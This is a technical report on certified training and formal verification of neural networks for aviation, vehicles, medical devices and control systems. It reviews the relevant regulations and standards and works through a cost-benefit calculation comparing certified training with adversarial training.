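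- If-then rules, in which the estimate must fall within an expected range whenever the inputs lie within given ranges.

The first two apply around test points, and the if-then rules apply over regions. A monotonicity proof may be more useful to a maintenance engineer than a robustness proof, because an estimate that rises as a bearing wears out is plainly wrong. The radii also suit the hazard better than those of most image benchmarks, since a faulty or badly calibrated sensor can easily be wrong by 5%.

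Robustness has a broader meaning in aviation than in the image benchmarks. The Collins presentation describes it as how a system responds near the boundary of its operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed it for. It compares this with testing conventional software on abnormal inputs. A certificate around a typical test image doesn't cover inputs near that boundary.

### Driving and robotics

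For a robot, a small camera movement is a more realistic change than an independent change to every pixel. MetaRoom tests networks that recognise 20 kinds of indoor object against such movements. The researchers use a dense three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate how the image changes as the camera moves forwards or turns. They record each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement, then use a verifier to try to prove that the network correctly classifies every image whose pixels stay within those ranges.

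The movements are extremely small. Ladner and colleagues give examples of 0.00001 metres forwards or backwards and 0.00025 degrees of rotation. A robot moving at one metre per second covers the first distance in ten millionths of a second. Covering one centimetre either way would take 1,000 proofs for a single starting view, and combining this with rotations of up to one degree either way would take 4 million. The box also contains many images that no camera movement could produce, because it lets every pixel vary independently. MetaRoom is therefore based on a real physical change, but the proofs cover too little of it to support a safety argument for a moving robot.

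Other researchers reduce the number of inputs by placing an image generator in front of the network. In one contest problem, the generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead of a car, and four other numbers control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. Together, the two networks have five inputs, even though the picture has thousands of pixels.

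The same idea works for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers for environmental changes, so verifiers can prove properties over ranges of positions and headings. The proof covers only images the generator can produce. If the generator has never learned to produce a wet taxiway at sunset, the proof doesn't cover that case. Before relying on such a proof, an engineer would need separate evidence that the generator can produce the images the real camera will capture.

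Verification of traffic-sign recognition is still pointwise, meaning it covers only small changes to individual test images. The contest includes three networks whose weights are mostly +1 or −1, which saves memory and energy in a car. It checks each network on three images at five radii, for a total of 45 properties. These are enough to compare verifiers, but nine images are too few to support a claim about a vehicle on the road.

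### Medicine

The medical case in VNN-COMP 2026, safeNLP, concerns text. A chatbot that answers health questions could use a small network to recognise queries that need special handling. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the small network assigns the list to one of two classes.

The researchers rewrote each sentence without changing its meaning, for example by changing characters or words or by paraphrasing it. They took the smallest box containing the numbers that represent all the rewritten versions, and the verifier has to prove that the network assigns every point in the box to the right class. This is closer to a real hazard than a fixed ε, because the box comes from things that patients might type. However, a new paraphrase can fall outside the box, and many points inside it don't correspond to any sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the language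 model that produces the numbers.

The researchers trained the network adversarially, using PGD to search inside the boxes. The contest allowed 20 seconds for each of 1,080 properties, which came from this task and a second one in which a chatbot must recognise when someone asks whether it is human. Ladner and colleagues present safeNLP as a benchmark and report no trial on patients.

Results for a text filter don't show what the drawbacks of certified training would be for scans or heart signals. A manufacturer would first have to decide which changes to these inputs matter, such as a different scanner, a patient who moves, or electrical noise from a loose electrode. Noise has a natural limit that engineers can measure and use as ε. A different scanner can alter contrast across the whole image, and certified training handled that kind of change badly on ordinary photographs.

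### Control systems

Region-wide proofs have gone furthest in control, where a network's inputs are often a few physical quantities. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys methods that train a second network, called a neural certificate, alongside the controller. Unlike a robustness certificate for an image, a verified neural certificate proves that the controlled system is safe or stable.

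The proof has to establish a region of states from which the controller can stay safe indefinitely. For example, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared must not hit a wall 10 metres away. If it is travelling at 20 metres per second, it needs 25 metres to stop, so a crash is already unavoidable even though the car has not hit anything yet. At 10 metres per second it needs only 6.25 metres, so it can still stop in time.

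Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, train a network V to mark out this region, which consists of all states x with V(x) ≤ 0. Let h(x) ≤ 0 express the safety rule, and let f(x) be the state one time step later under the controller. The verifier has to prove, for every state in the region, that

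h(x) ≤ 0 and V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

The first condition means the system is safe now. The second means it will still be in the region one step later, so by repetition it stays safe for all time.

Training has three stages. The network first learns an approximate region from sampled states. In a simple two-dimensional task, this region was too large and included states that were not safe. In the second, adversarial stage, a search finds many states that break a condition, and the network trains on them. Such states become rarer during training, and the usual search is inefficient along the edge of the region, so Yang and colleagues turn the search direction to follow the edge. In the last stage, a verifier looks for remaining counterexamples, and the network trains on each one until none is left.

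One drawback is that the region marked as safe can shrink, because a network can satisfy both conditions more easily by marking fewer states. In some of the experiments, the region disappeared. A robot with a very small region has to be overcautious, much as a certified classifier loses natural accuracy. Yang and colleagues counter the shrinkage with a penalty that expands the region to include safe states from which the system enters it in one step.

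Verification also takes a long time, and needed more than two hours for a fairly small network with four state variables. To shorten it, Yang and colleagues train the network to have fewer linear pieces by penalising it when neighbouring states switch on different ReLUs. Like certified training, this makes the proof easier but risks making the network less accurate. Their method produced verified networks for all nine tasks in their benchmark, cersyve, which have two to six state variables. They note that earlier verified controllers for six-dimensional humanoid and drone models took hours to train and had small safe regions.

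The drone controller in the table is the clearest example of certified training in control. Its developers used CT-BaB, which computes bounds over parts of the state space during training and splits the difficult parts. The controller is paired with an energy-like function that must decrease as the drone moves, so that the drone settles instead of drifting away. Verifiers check this condition for states between two levels of the function. For simplicity, the developers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The proof therefore holds for this approximation, and a real drone carrying a load in gusty wind may move differently. For the proof to cover the real drone, engineers would have to bound the difference and include it in the proof.

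*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) addresses a related error, the one a network makes in solving the equation for the safe region. It alternates between training and verification until it has proved that this error stays below a chosen limit over the entire domain. Engineers can then use the limit to derive regions that are certain to be large enough or small enough. This accounts for the network's error, but the equation still has to describe the real system.

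Researchers disagree about how much certified training contributes here. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) describes certified and adversarial training of control certificates as often too conservative or lacking formal guarantees, and presents training in a loop with a verifier as a better option. The two approaches can be combined, since training with bounds makes a network easier to verify and the verifier's counterexamples show where it still fails.

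Another way to reduce the work is to postpone part of it until the system is running. The method in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) predicts where the system could go over a short horizon and verifies the certificate only there, which avoids proving anything about states the system never approaches. The system then needs a safe fallback in case a check fails, and enough time to use it.

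In control, ε can also come directly from a known hazard. In *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a radio to choose its frequency, power and signal format while others try to jam it. They assumed a bound on the error in the radio's measurements of the jamming and used it as the perturbation radius. One version, trained with PGD, varied only a little under such errors. The other narrows the range of estimated values for each action so that the errors can't change which action ranks best, and its choices stayed stable throughout the tolerated range. The results come from simulation and the training was not certified, but a radius based on sensor error is much easier to defend in a safety argument than 2/255 of a pixel's range.

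### Use outside the laboratory

None of the systems described above is a product in service that used certified training. The closest to industrial use is a lift-control application by Pandolfo and Pulina. They use one small network to identify the type of anomaly in a lift and another to predict its size, and they formally verify that both are locally robust. As with ACAS Xu, verification was practical because the networks were small. Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certification research had remained at low technology readiness levels. A manufacturer considering certified training for a camera or scanner would therefore be among the first to use it in service, and would have to gather most of the evidence on its own system.

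## How regulators, standards and practitioners weigh robustness against compute

No rule requires manufacturers to use certified training. Regulators generally ask for evidence that an AI system is robust enough for its purpose and leave the training method to the developer. The table lists the main texts and their legal status in October 2026.

| Text | Status | Place of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
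| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not mentioned |
| EASA concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02 | Guidance | A promising way to show robustness |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary standard | Its whole subject |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | Voluntary specification | Left to the manufacturer |
| US FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Non-binding recommendations | Not required |
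| Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | Binding in Great Britain | Not mentioned |

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a legal duty to withstand adversarial examples. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make the model err. They must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

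The article does not specify a perturbation radius, a minimum certified accuracy or a training method. It also allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, such as a backup system. A company could therefore try to comply by combining adversarial training with a monitor that rejects suspicious inputs and a safe fallback. A company that chose certified training would still have to show that its model's natural accuracy was appropriate. That would be hard if the model lost as much natural accuracy as MTL-IBP does on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

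These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force only days before they were due to start, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in products that EU law already regulates. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the harmonised standards. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the standards may define what "appropriate" means in practice.

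Systems in service before these dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. A manufacturer that retrains an older network would need to know whether a new training method counts as a significant design change.

The Act applies in full to medical devices, but for cars, aircraft and trains it relies mainly on each sector's own legislation to bring in the AI requirements. It no longer applies directly to machinery either. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion article critical of this change, notes that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the separate Machinery Regulation. The article gives the example of a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a person and never triggers the emergency brake. Until the Commission acts, the truck's maker has no equivalent AI-specific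 duty under EU law.

### What EASA would accept as evidence

EASA has given more detail than most regulators on how a proof could count as evidence. Its current guidance is Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. In June 2026 it proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026). The comment period ended on 12 August.

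Binding rules are further off. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which it presents as its response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard for developing machine-learning systems in aircraft, is also unfinished. Its planned date is the end of 2026, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of slides from ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical software.

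In Issue 02, EASA asks the applicant to choose measures of stability and robustness and set acceptable levels for them. The perturbation size used to measure stability should represent the system's operational design domain, so an applicant could not simply copy ε = 2/255 from an image benchmark.

Several of EASA's other objectives bear on certified training:

- The applicant has to explain how the loss function relates to the performance measures. For MTL-IBP, that means justifying the weight on the IBP loss.
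- The applicant has to analyse how sensitive training is to changes such as a different random starting point. Le and Cao's ten networks, whose certified accuracy varied widely with the seed, show why one good training run would not be enough.
- The applicant has to verify the trained model's stability under input fluctuations across the whole operational design domain, including unusual cases.
- The applicant has to verify robustness in adverse conditions. For a camera, these include snow and fog, and the tests should also cover inputs from outside the domain and adversarial inputs.

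EASA calls formal methods a "promising" means of compliance but adds that, in the current state of research, they appear limited to local evaluations. A proof could therefore count somewhat toward compliance, but certificates around test images would not cover the whole domain. Proofs that cover whole regions come closer to what EASA wants.

In the use of formal methods that EASA describes in most detail, a solver searches for inputs that fool the model, and the team adds them to the training data and retrains. This involves no certificate and resembles adversarial training with a more thorough attack.

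EASA's ForMuLA project showed that formal methods can address some of these objectives. But Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that regulators have issued no guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use. A company would have to agree with EASA case by case on how much testing a proof could replace.

For conventional aviation software, the DO-333 supplement, published in 2011, lets developers use formal analysis to meet some verification objectives otherwise met by testing. They must justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property true. Neural-network verifiers would presumably have to meet the same requirement, and VNN-COMP 2026 showed that some would not.

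### From test images to flight

EASA also asks for a quantified limit on how much worse a model could perform in operation than in development. One family of limits comes from statistical learning theory. With N training examples, a model of complexity d (its VC dimension) and a permitted failure probability δ, the gap is less than

√[ (d × log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N ].

For a model with complexity d = 10,000, trained on N = 50,000 examples, with δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.68, so accuracy in flight could be as much as 68 percentage points below accuracy in training. Reducing the limit to one percentage point would take about 1.2 billion examples. CNN7 has more than 10 million weights, so its complexity is probably far higher than 10,000. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

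In the meantime, it suggests limits that are based on a large separate test set and do not depend on the model's complexity. These limits also work for certified accuracy. Suppose a verifier certifies 64.41% of 10,000 images that were not used in training or tuning. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, we can then be 99% confident that the certified share of similar images is at least 62.9%.

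EASA says that for safety-related applications the test set should share no data point with the training or validation sets. If a team adjusts its training after a poor test result, it may need to collect a new test set. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers commonly choose their settings on the test images, so the published accuracy figures for certified training would often fail this standard. For an aircraft manufacturer, collecting new flight data after each failed attempt could cost more than the training.

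EASA also requires the applicant to assess any optimisation made after training, such as storing the weights with fewer digits to suit the onboard computer. The team should therefore verify the version that will run on the aircraft.

### Standards for proofs and for road vehicles

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023) gives a general method for selecting, applying and managing formal methods for neural networks. These methods return a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

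Local robustness is an example of what the standard calls stability, meaning that the output stays the same as the input varies. The contents list from ISO (2023) also includes sensitivity (how much the output changes), relevance (which inputs influence the output) and reachability (which outputs the network can reach). The permitted techniques include abstract interpretation, the family to which IBP belongs, and solvers, which can search for exact answers.

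Certified training can greatly reduce the number of inconclusive answers, as it did on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. A manufacturer planning to use ISO/IEC 24029-2 therefore has a reason to consider certified training, even though the standard concerns the finished network.

Robustness can also be assessed without formal proof. A companion ISO draft, ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers statistical methods for assessing the same kind of robustness. Another ISO draft, on verifying and validating AI systems, singles out formal verification for safety-critical applications but lists it as one of several approaches.

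The current AI safety document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. It builds on the car industry's existing standards for faults in electronics and for hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in poor light. Manufacturers derive safety requirements for the AI component, collect evidence that it meets them and use that evidence to argue that the component is safe. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, so it went through a lighter approval process than a full international standard.

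A carmaker could use certified accuracy as evidence in a safety argument, but it would first have to link small pixel changes to a hazard on the road.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. The draft recommends that manufacturers describe how they developed the model, test it on data that represent the intended patients, and report results for important subgroups. Its cybersecurity section lists model evasion, in which someone alters inputs to cause wrong classifications, alongside threats such as data poisoning. FDA guidance, draft or final, does not bind manufacturers.

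Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-capable devices to have processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. A manufacturer could cite certified training as one of these processes, but the law does not give a proof more weight than a well-designed test.

Lower natural accuracy could make approval harder. Manufacturers bring most devices that need FDA review to the US market by showing that the new device is at least as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. They would have trouble showing this for scan-reading software that missed more tumours than the existing device, even if a verifier had proved the software robust.

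The FDA also lets manufacturers plan for retraining. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes each future change, how it will test it, and its risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Each retrained network must still pass the planned tests, so a company that promised a minimum certified accuracy in its plan would have to run the verifier again for every update.

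### The British rule on reasonable cost

British health and safety law has an explicit rule for weighing the cost of a safety measure. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Designers and manufacturers of work equipment have a similar duty. Engineers usually call this reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

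The usual reading of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of a tunnel collapsed. Under that reading, a company may refuse a measure only if the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In a criminal case, the company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

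No law defines "grossly" as a number. Evidence to the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station suggested that costs could be up to three times the benefit for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the suggested factor ranged from two to ten, depending on the level of risk.

Suppose a British manufacturer makes forklift trucks that brake automatically for people. Training the vision network the standard way takes 200 GPU-hours at £3 an hour. Certified training would prevent an expected 0.01 deaths over the life of the fleet. At £2 million per death prevented, roughly the value British government departments use, the benefit is £20,000.

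With a factor of three, the manufacturer could refuse only if the extra cost exceeded £60,000. That would pay for 20,000 extra GPU-hours, or a training multiple of 101. A training multiple of six would add only £3,000, so the manufacturer could not refuse because of the longer training alone. But tuning, verification and engineers' salaries also count, and six months of an engineer's time could use up most of the £60,000.

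Lower natural accuracy can cancel the safety benefit. If the certified network missed more people and caused an expected 0.02 deaths, it would cause twice as many deaths as it was meant to prevent, and the rule would give no reason to adopt it, however little the training cost. The estimate of 0.01 deaths prevented is also the least reliable number in the example, because it depends on how often anyone would attack a forklift's camera or how often natural disturbances would stay within ε.

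British companies usually start by showing that they follow established good practice. Certified training is not established practice in any industry, so an inspector is unlikely to ask why a company didn't use it. That could change if a few manufacturers adopted it successfully.

The rule applies only under British law, and the alternatives treat cost differently. The EU's AI Act requires providers to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". EU medical device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Neither requirement refers to money, so developers have less room to refuse a measure because training is slow. Lower accuracy would still be a good objection, since it worsens the balance of benefit and risk. Even in Britain, the benchmark for self-driving cars under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is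 the safety of a careful and competent human driver.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the aviation regulator EASA (2026) states the looser principle that assurance effort should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. It also says that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if all its outputs are independently verified. The same principle would favour checking each of a neural-network verifier's proofs with a second program, which might be easier than qualifying the verifier.

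### What practitioners report

Surveys give little direct evidence about how companies weigh robustness against compute. The best-known studies date from 2020 to 2024, before much of today's AI was in use, so they describe past practice better than current practice.

In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft published interviews with 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems. Twenty-five said they did not have the right tools, though that figure does not show how many used defences against adversarial examples. The organisations worried more about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, than about adversarial examples.

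Jaron Mink and colleagues looked for reasons in 2023 by interviewing 21 data scientists and engineers. They found three main barriers to using defences:

- Employers gave their staff little motivation or training in the subject.
- Practitioners could not judge how large the risk was for their own systems.
- Company structures and goals favoured other work.

In the same year, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues published a survey of 139 practitioners. Organisations that had faced threats, or thought they were likely targets, had more defences in place. In a second survey, of 271 practitioners in 2024, Grosse and others compared the attacks that researchers study with the way companies use AI. They found that researchers often assume attackers know more about a system than they usually could.

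None of these studies reports how many practitioners use certified training or how much extra training time they would accept. A practitioner who says tools are missing might still reject certified training after seeing its effect on natural accuracy. The samples also mix many kinds of company, and a bank's answer about fraud detection is weak evidence about a maker of heart monitors.

Regulations are a poor guide to which training methods manufacturers actually choose. They set out what a manufacturer must argue, but the argument itself usually stays in a confidential file. Such files could show which training methods engineers considered and why they rejected them. Without them, it is unclear why no known products use certified training. Possible reasons include lower accuracy, unsuitable threat models, slow verification and unfamiliarity.

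De Palma and colleagues, who studied certified training as an aid to adversarial training, observe that accuracy under strong attacks is still the most widely used measure of robustness among researchers. They attribute this to verifiers, which scale poorly and give loose bounds, and do not list training time as a reason.

### Is training time a serious cost?

Vaishnavi and colleagues argue that repeated retraining with slow methods would burden companies that constantly redeploy their models. Companies may retrain because they have new data or a better network design. As examples of new designs, the researchers cite five generations of image classifiers released between 2016 and 2021, each of which aimed to be more accurate, smaller or both.

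This argument is strongest for online services that can replace a model every week. In aviation, EASA does not currently accept systems that keep learning in operation, so each approved network stays fixed until the manufacturer submits a new version. Aviation networks are therefore trained less often, and each new version needs new evidence.

Figures from safety-critical and security-critical work suggest that producing that evidence can take far more money or effort than the training. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to that kernel, compared with about two for designing and writing its 8,700 lines of C. In the 2025 financial year, the FDA's standard fee for a medical-device application was $540,783 for its most demanding review and $24,335 for the more common kind. Nidhi Kalra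 and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers in the United States.

The longest tuning search that Kaulen and colleagues ran, 300 MTL-IBP trials on TinyImageNet, took 1,577 hours on one H100. At an assumed $3 an hour, that costs about $4,700, less than a fifth of the FDA's smaller fee. For a network of this size, training would cost little compared with assurance, even if a company repeated the search for every release.

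Larger networks could change this. A search on full ImageNet might take 28 years of processor time, which would cost roughly $740,000 at the same rate. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because none of the three assurance figures comes from a neural network in a regulated product.

De Palma and colleagues write that people in the field commonly consider robustness to strong attacks sufficient for many practical uses, even without a proof, although they cite no survey of that opinion. They doubt that it is sufficient for safety-critical systems, where a stronger or unfamiliar attack could still succeed.

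The experiments also make the choice between certified and adversarial training less clear-cut. On CIFAR-10, with shallower networks, longer training schedules and large perturbation radii, plain IBP withstood attacks better than training against a ten-step PGD attack.

Kaulen and colleagues decline to say whether natural or certified accuracy matters more, and leave practitioners to choose based on their requirements. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but a safety engineer still has to work out how much harm each kind of error would cause.

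Others would put the effort into the system around the network. In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that much research on small perturbations did not assume a realistic attacker, since a real one could often use a completely different input. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues made a similar case in 2023 in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, finding that attackers often get past machine-learning defences with simple tricks.

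ONR's *Characterisation of AI*, a report on the website of Britain's nuclear regulator, warns that tests can miss edge cases in poorly behaved AI models, which is a reason to favour proofs over testing. It also calls for monitors that limit what an AI system can do, a form of protection that can work even when the network is wrong.

A separate laser scanner could stop the forklift for any object in its path, whether or not the vision network recognised a person. The scanner would help in fog or with unfamiliar clothing as long as it still detected an obstacle, and an attacker would have to fool both sensors. Certified training would then prevent fewer injuries than on a truck that relied on the camera alone. A tumour classifier has no such simple second sensor, so its own robustness matters more.

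## A worked calculation of when slower training pays

A team can choose between certified and adversarial training by estimating the harm each network would cause and then adding the cost of computing. In the illustrative model below, the accuracy figures come from published experiments, but the harms, attack rates and prices are assumptions that a real project would have to replace with its own.

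### The break-even condition

Let q be the share of inputs altered by the worst change possible within ε, with the rest unaltered. An error does one unit of harm on an unaltered input and h units on an altered one. The alternative network has natural accuracy A and correctly classifies a share r of the altered inputs. The certified network has natural accuracy N and certified accuracy C, so it misclassifies at most a share 1 − C of the altered inputs.

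The expected harm per input is

alternative network: (1 − q)(1 − A) + qh(1 − r)

certified network, at most: (1 − q)(1 − N) + qh(1 − C).

The second total is smaller than the first when

qh(C − r) > (1 − q)(A − N).

If C is greater than r, dividing both sides by (1 − q)(C − r) gives

h × q/(1 − q) > (A − N)/(C − r).

The right-hand side is the natural accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy gained. If r is at least C, no attack rate satisfies the condition, because the team would give up natural accuracy for a guarantee no better than what it already has.

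On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues' PGD network has a natural accuracy of 88.67%. Their MTL-IBP network has a natural accuracy of 78.82% and a certified accuracy of 64.41%. The assumption most favourable to certified training is that a capable attacker can defeat the PGD network on every image, so r = 0. The right-hand side is then 9.85/64.41, or 0.153, and if h = 1, q must exceed 13%. The MTL-IBP network of the same size from VNN-COMP 2026 has 83.54% natural and 66.04% certified accuracy, which lowers the threshold to 7%.

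If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the thresholds fall to 0.15% and 0.08%, or about one input in 650 and one in 1,300. An attacker who wants to cause a crash may well choose a moment when an error would do that much harm.

However, r is probably not zero. Attacks on the PGD network failed on 72.41% of the test images. If that is its true robust accuracy, the condition fails for both certified networks at any values of q and h. Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network would reach only 67.69% even if every image on which attacks failed were counted, with or without a proof. The case for certified training on this benchmark therefore depends on doubt about r.

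### How much doubt is enough

Expected harm changes in proportion to r, so a team that is unsure of r can use its average value. Let p be the probability that someone finds an attack that defeats the PGD network completely. If nobody does, r stays at 72.41%, so the average is (1 − p) × 72.41%.

This average falls below the certified accuracy of Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network when p exceeds 11%, and below that of the 2026 network when p exceeds 9%. Above those levels, the required attack rate falls quickly. The table gives the smallest q at which certified training causes less harm.

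| Chance of a complete break (p) | MTL-IBP 2025, h = 1 | MTL-IBP 2025, h = 100 | MTL-IBP 2026, h = 1 | MTL-IBP 2026, h = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never | Never | 85% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 60% | 1.5% | 39% | 0.63% |
| 50% | 26% | 0.35% | 15% | 0.17% |
| 100% | 13% | 0.15% | 7% | 0.08% |

A complete break is an extreme assumption, given how well PGD training has withstood new attacks so far. If the attack only lowered r to 50%, p would have to exceed 36% for the 2025 network and 28% for the 2026 one before certified training could be worthwhile at all.

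A team that now uses standard training could switch to PGD training first. If attacks always defeat its current network, the switch would lower natural accuracy by 2.6 points and raise robust accuracy by up to 72.41 points. It would be worthwhile once q exceeded 3.5% with h = 1, or 0.04% with h = 100. For a direct switch to the 2025 MTL-IBP network, the corresponding thresholds are 16% and 0.19%. Adversarial training is therefore the better choice over a wide range of attack rates, unless the team has serious doubts about r.

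On easier tasks, even slight doubt about PGD's adversarial accuracy is enough to favor certified training. For handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1, Mao and colleagues' TAPS network has 99.16% natural and 98.52% certified accuracy, while PGD has 99.47% natural and 98.97% adversarial accuracy. A 0.5% chance of a complete break brings PGD's expected adversarial accuracy below TAPS's certified accuracy. With a 1% chance and h = 100, certified training is the better choice once q exceeds 0.6%.

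The opposite holds for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where MTL-IBP loses 24 points of natural accuracy. With h = 1, q must exceed 41% even if r = 0.

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee against these attacks. Mao and colleagues compared their networks with a recent version of it on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its best certified accuracy was 51.98%, with a natural accuracy of only 65.47%. It would need an attack rate of 31% to break even with a PGD network for which r = 0.

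### Adding the computing bill

The cost of computing is

price per hour × [one-off search + number of versions × (training + verification)].

The table uses the hours that Kaulen and colleagues measured for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and an assumed price of $3 an hour for an H100. The one-off search takes 445 hours, with 237 for tuning and 208 for comparing the finalists with a 100-second limit per image. Each later version takes 0.8 hours to train and 132 hours to verify with a 1,000-second limit per image. The last row uses an assumed standard training cost of $50 million and an assumed training multiple of six.

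| Case | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained once | 577 | $1,700 |
| Same network, retrained weekly for a year | 7,350 | $22,000 |
| Same, with every weekly check limited to 100 seconds per image | about 1,600 | $4,700 |
| Very large model, one extra-slow run | – | $250 million extra |

The first three rows include all the hours for certified training. Adversarial training would also need its own search, so certified training adds fewer hours than these totals.

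For the network retrained weekly, training takes 41 of the roughly 6,900 hours outside the search, and verification takes the rest, so a faster training method would hardly reduce the total time. A smaller network might reduce it more, because Kaulen and colleagues' search took 114 hours for a five-layer network, compared with 237 for CNN7. One of the five-layer networks was also on the combined front for MTL-IBP, although these architecture tests used a shorter time limit, which may favour small networks.

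Certified training adds far more to the cost of the very large model because the multiple applies to a much larger starting cost. If a company valued preventing a death at $10 million, the extra $250 million would have to prevent 25 deaths, whereas $1,700 would have to prevent only 0.00017. The multiple of six is also only an estimate for CNN7, and nobody knows whether it holds for much larger models. The company might also get no useful proof for its money, since some of the contest's properties for VGGNet-16, the largest network that Ladner and colleagues describe, allow only a single pixel to change.

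To combine money and harm, let n be the number of inputs in a year and L the cost of an ordinary error in dollars. Certified training pays when

n × L × [qh(C − r) − (1 − q)(A − N)] > yearly cost of computing.

Suppose a system classifies a million inputs a year, with L = $1, h = 100 and a 50% chance that PGD training will break completely. If we ignore computing costs, the 2025 MTL-IBP network pays once q exceeds 0.35%. Including the cost of weekly retraining raises this threshold to 0.43%. If the system handles only 10,000 inputs a year, the same cost raises it to 8%. Computing costs therefore matter most when a system makes few decisions or each error does little harm.

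### Testing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that attacked inputs are a random sample, but attackers can choose which inputs to alter. Someone who can examine the network in advance will pick an image on which an attack works, and both networks have many such images. Even an attacker who can't choose may be able to try again. With ten independent images, the probability that at least one attack succeeds would be 96% against the PGD network, if its true robust accuracy is 72.41%, and between 98% and 99% against the 2025 MTL-IBP network. If attacks on the PGD network always succeeded, the advantage of certified training would fall from 64 percentage points for one attempt to about one point for ten.

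Attempts are rarely independent; successive camera frames, for example, look alike. Some attackers also get only one chance, as with a forged scan in a patient's file. The formula suits these cases better than it suits an online service that anyone can query thousands of times.

Attackers can also exceed ε. If only a tenth of attacks stay within it, and the two networks do equally well against the rest, the benefit of certified training falls to a tenth. With h = 100 and r = 0, the threshold for the 2025 network rises from 0.15% to 1.5%. Attackers may respond to certificates by using larger changes, so the share of attacks within ε could fall after the team has paid for the training.

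Errors also differ in how much harm they do. In *Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity* (2021), Wang, Eykholt and colleagues gave the example of a car that only changes its speed if it reads a 40 speed-limit sign as a 30, but halts suddenly if it reads it as a stop sign. They argue that similar classes are often the least harmful to confuse. Such classes are also the hardest to separate robustly, because the boxes around their images can overlap. One of their certified networks labelled a dog as a cat 33.53% of the time but as a car only 7.48%.

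Wang and colleagues therefore use a small radius between similar classes and a large one between dissimilar classes. One version groups the classes automatically and adds two worst-case losses, one for confusion within a group and one for confusion between groups. In theory, this takes no more computation than ordinary certified training. Another version trains a tree of networks. The first network might separate animals from vehicles, and later ones would then identify the type. Compared with CROWN-IBP, the method reduced natural error on CIFAR-10 by up to 30.89% at the larger radius and preserved robustness between dissimilar groups. The comparison used a small network and a baseline with 57.10% natural error, so the gain over a well-tuned modern network may be smaller.

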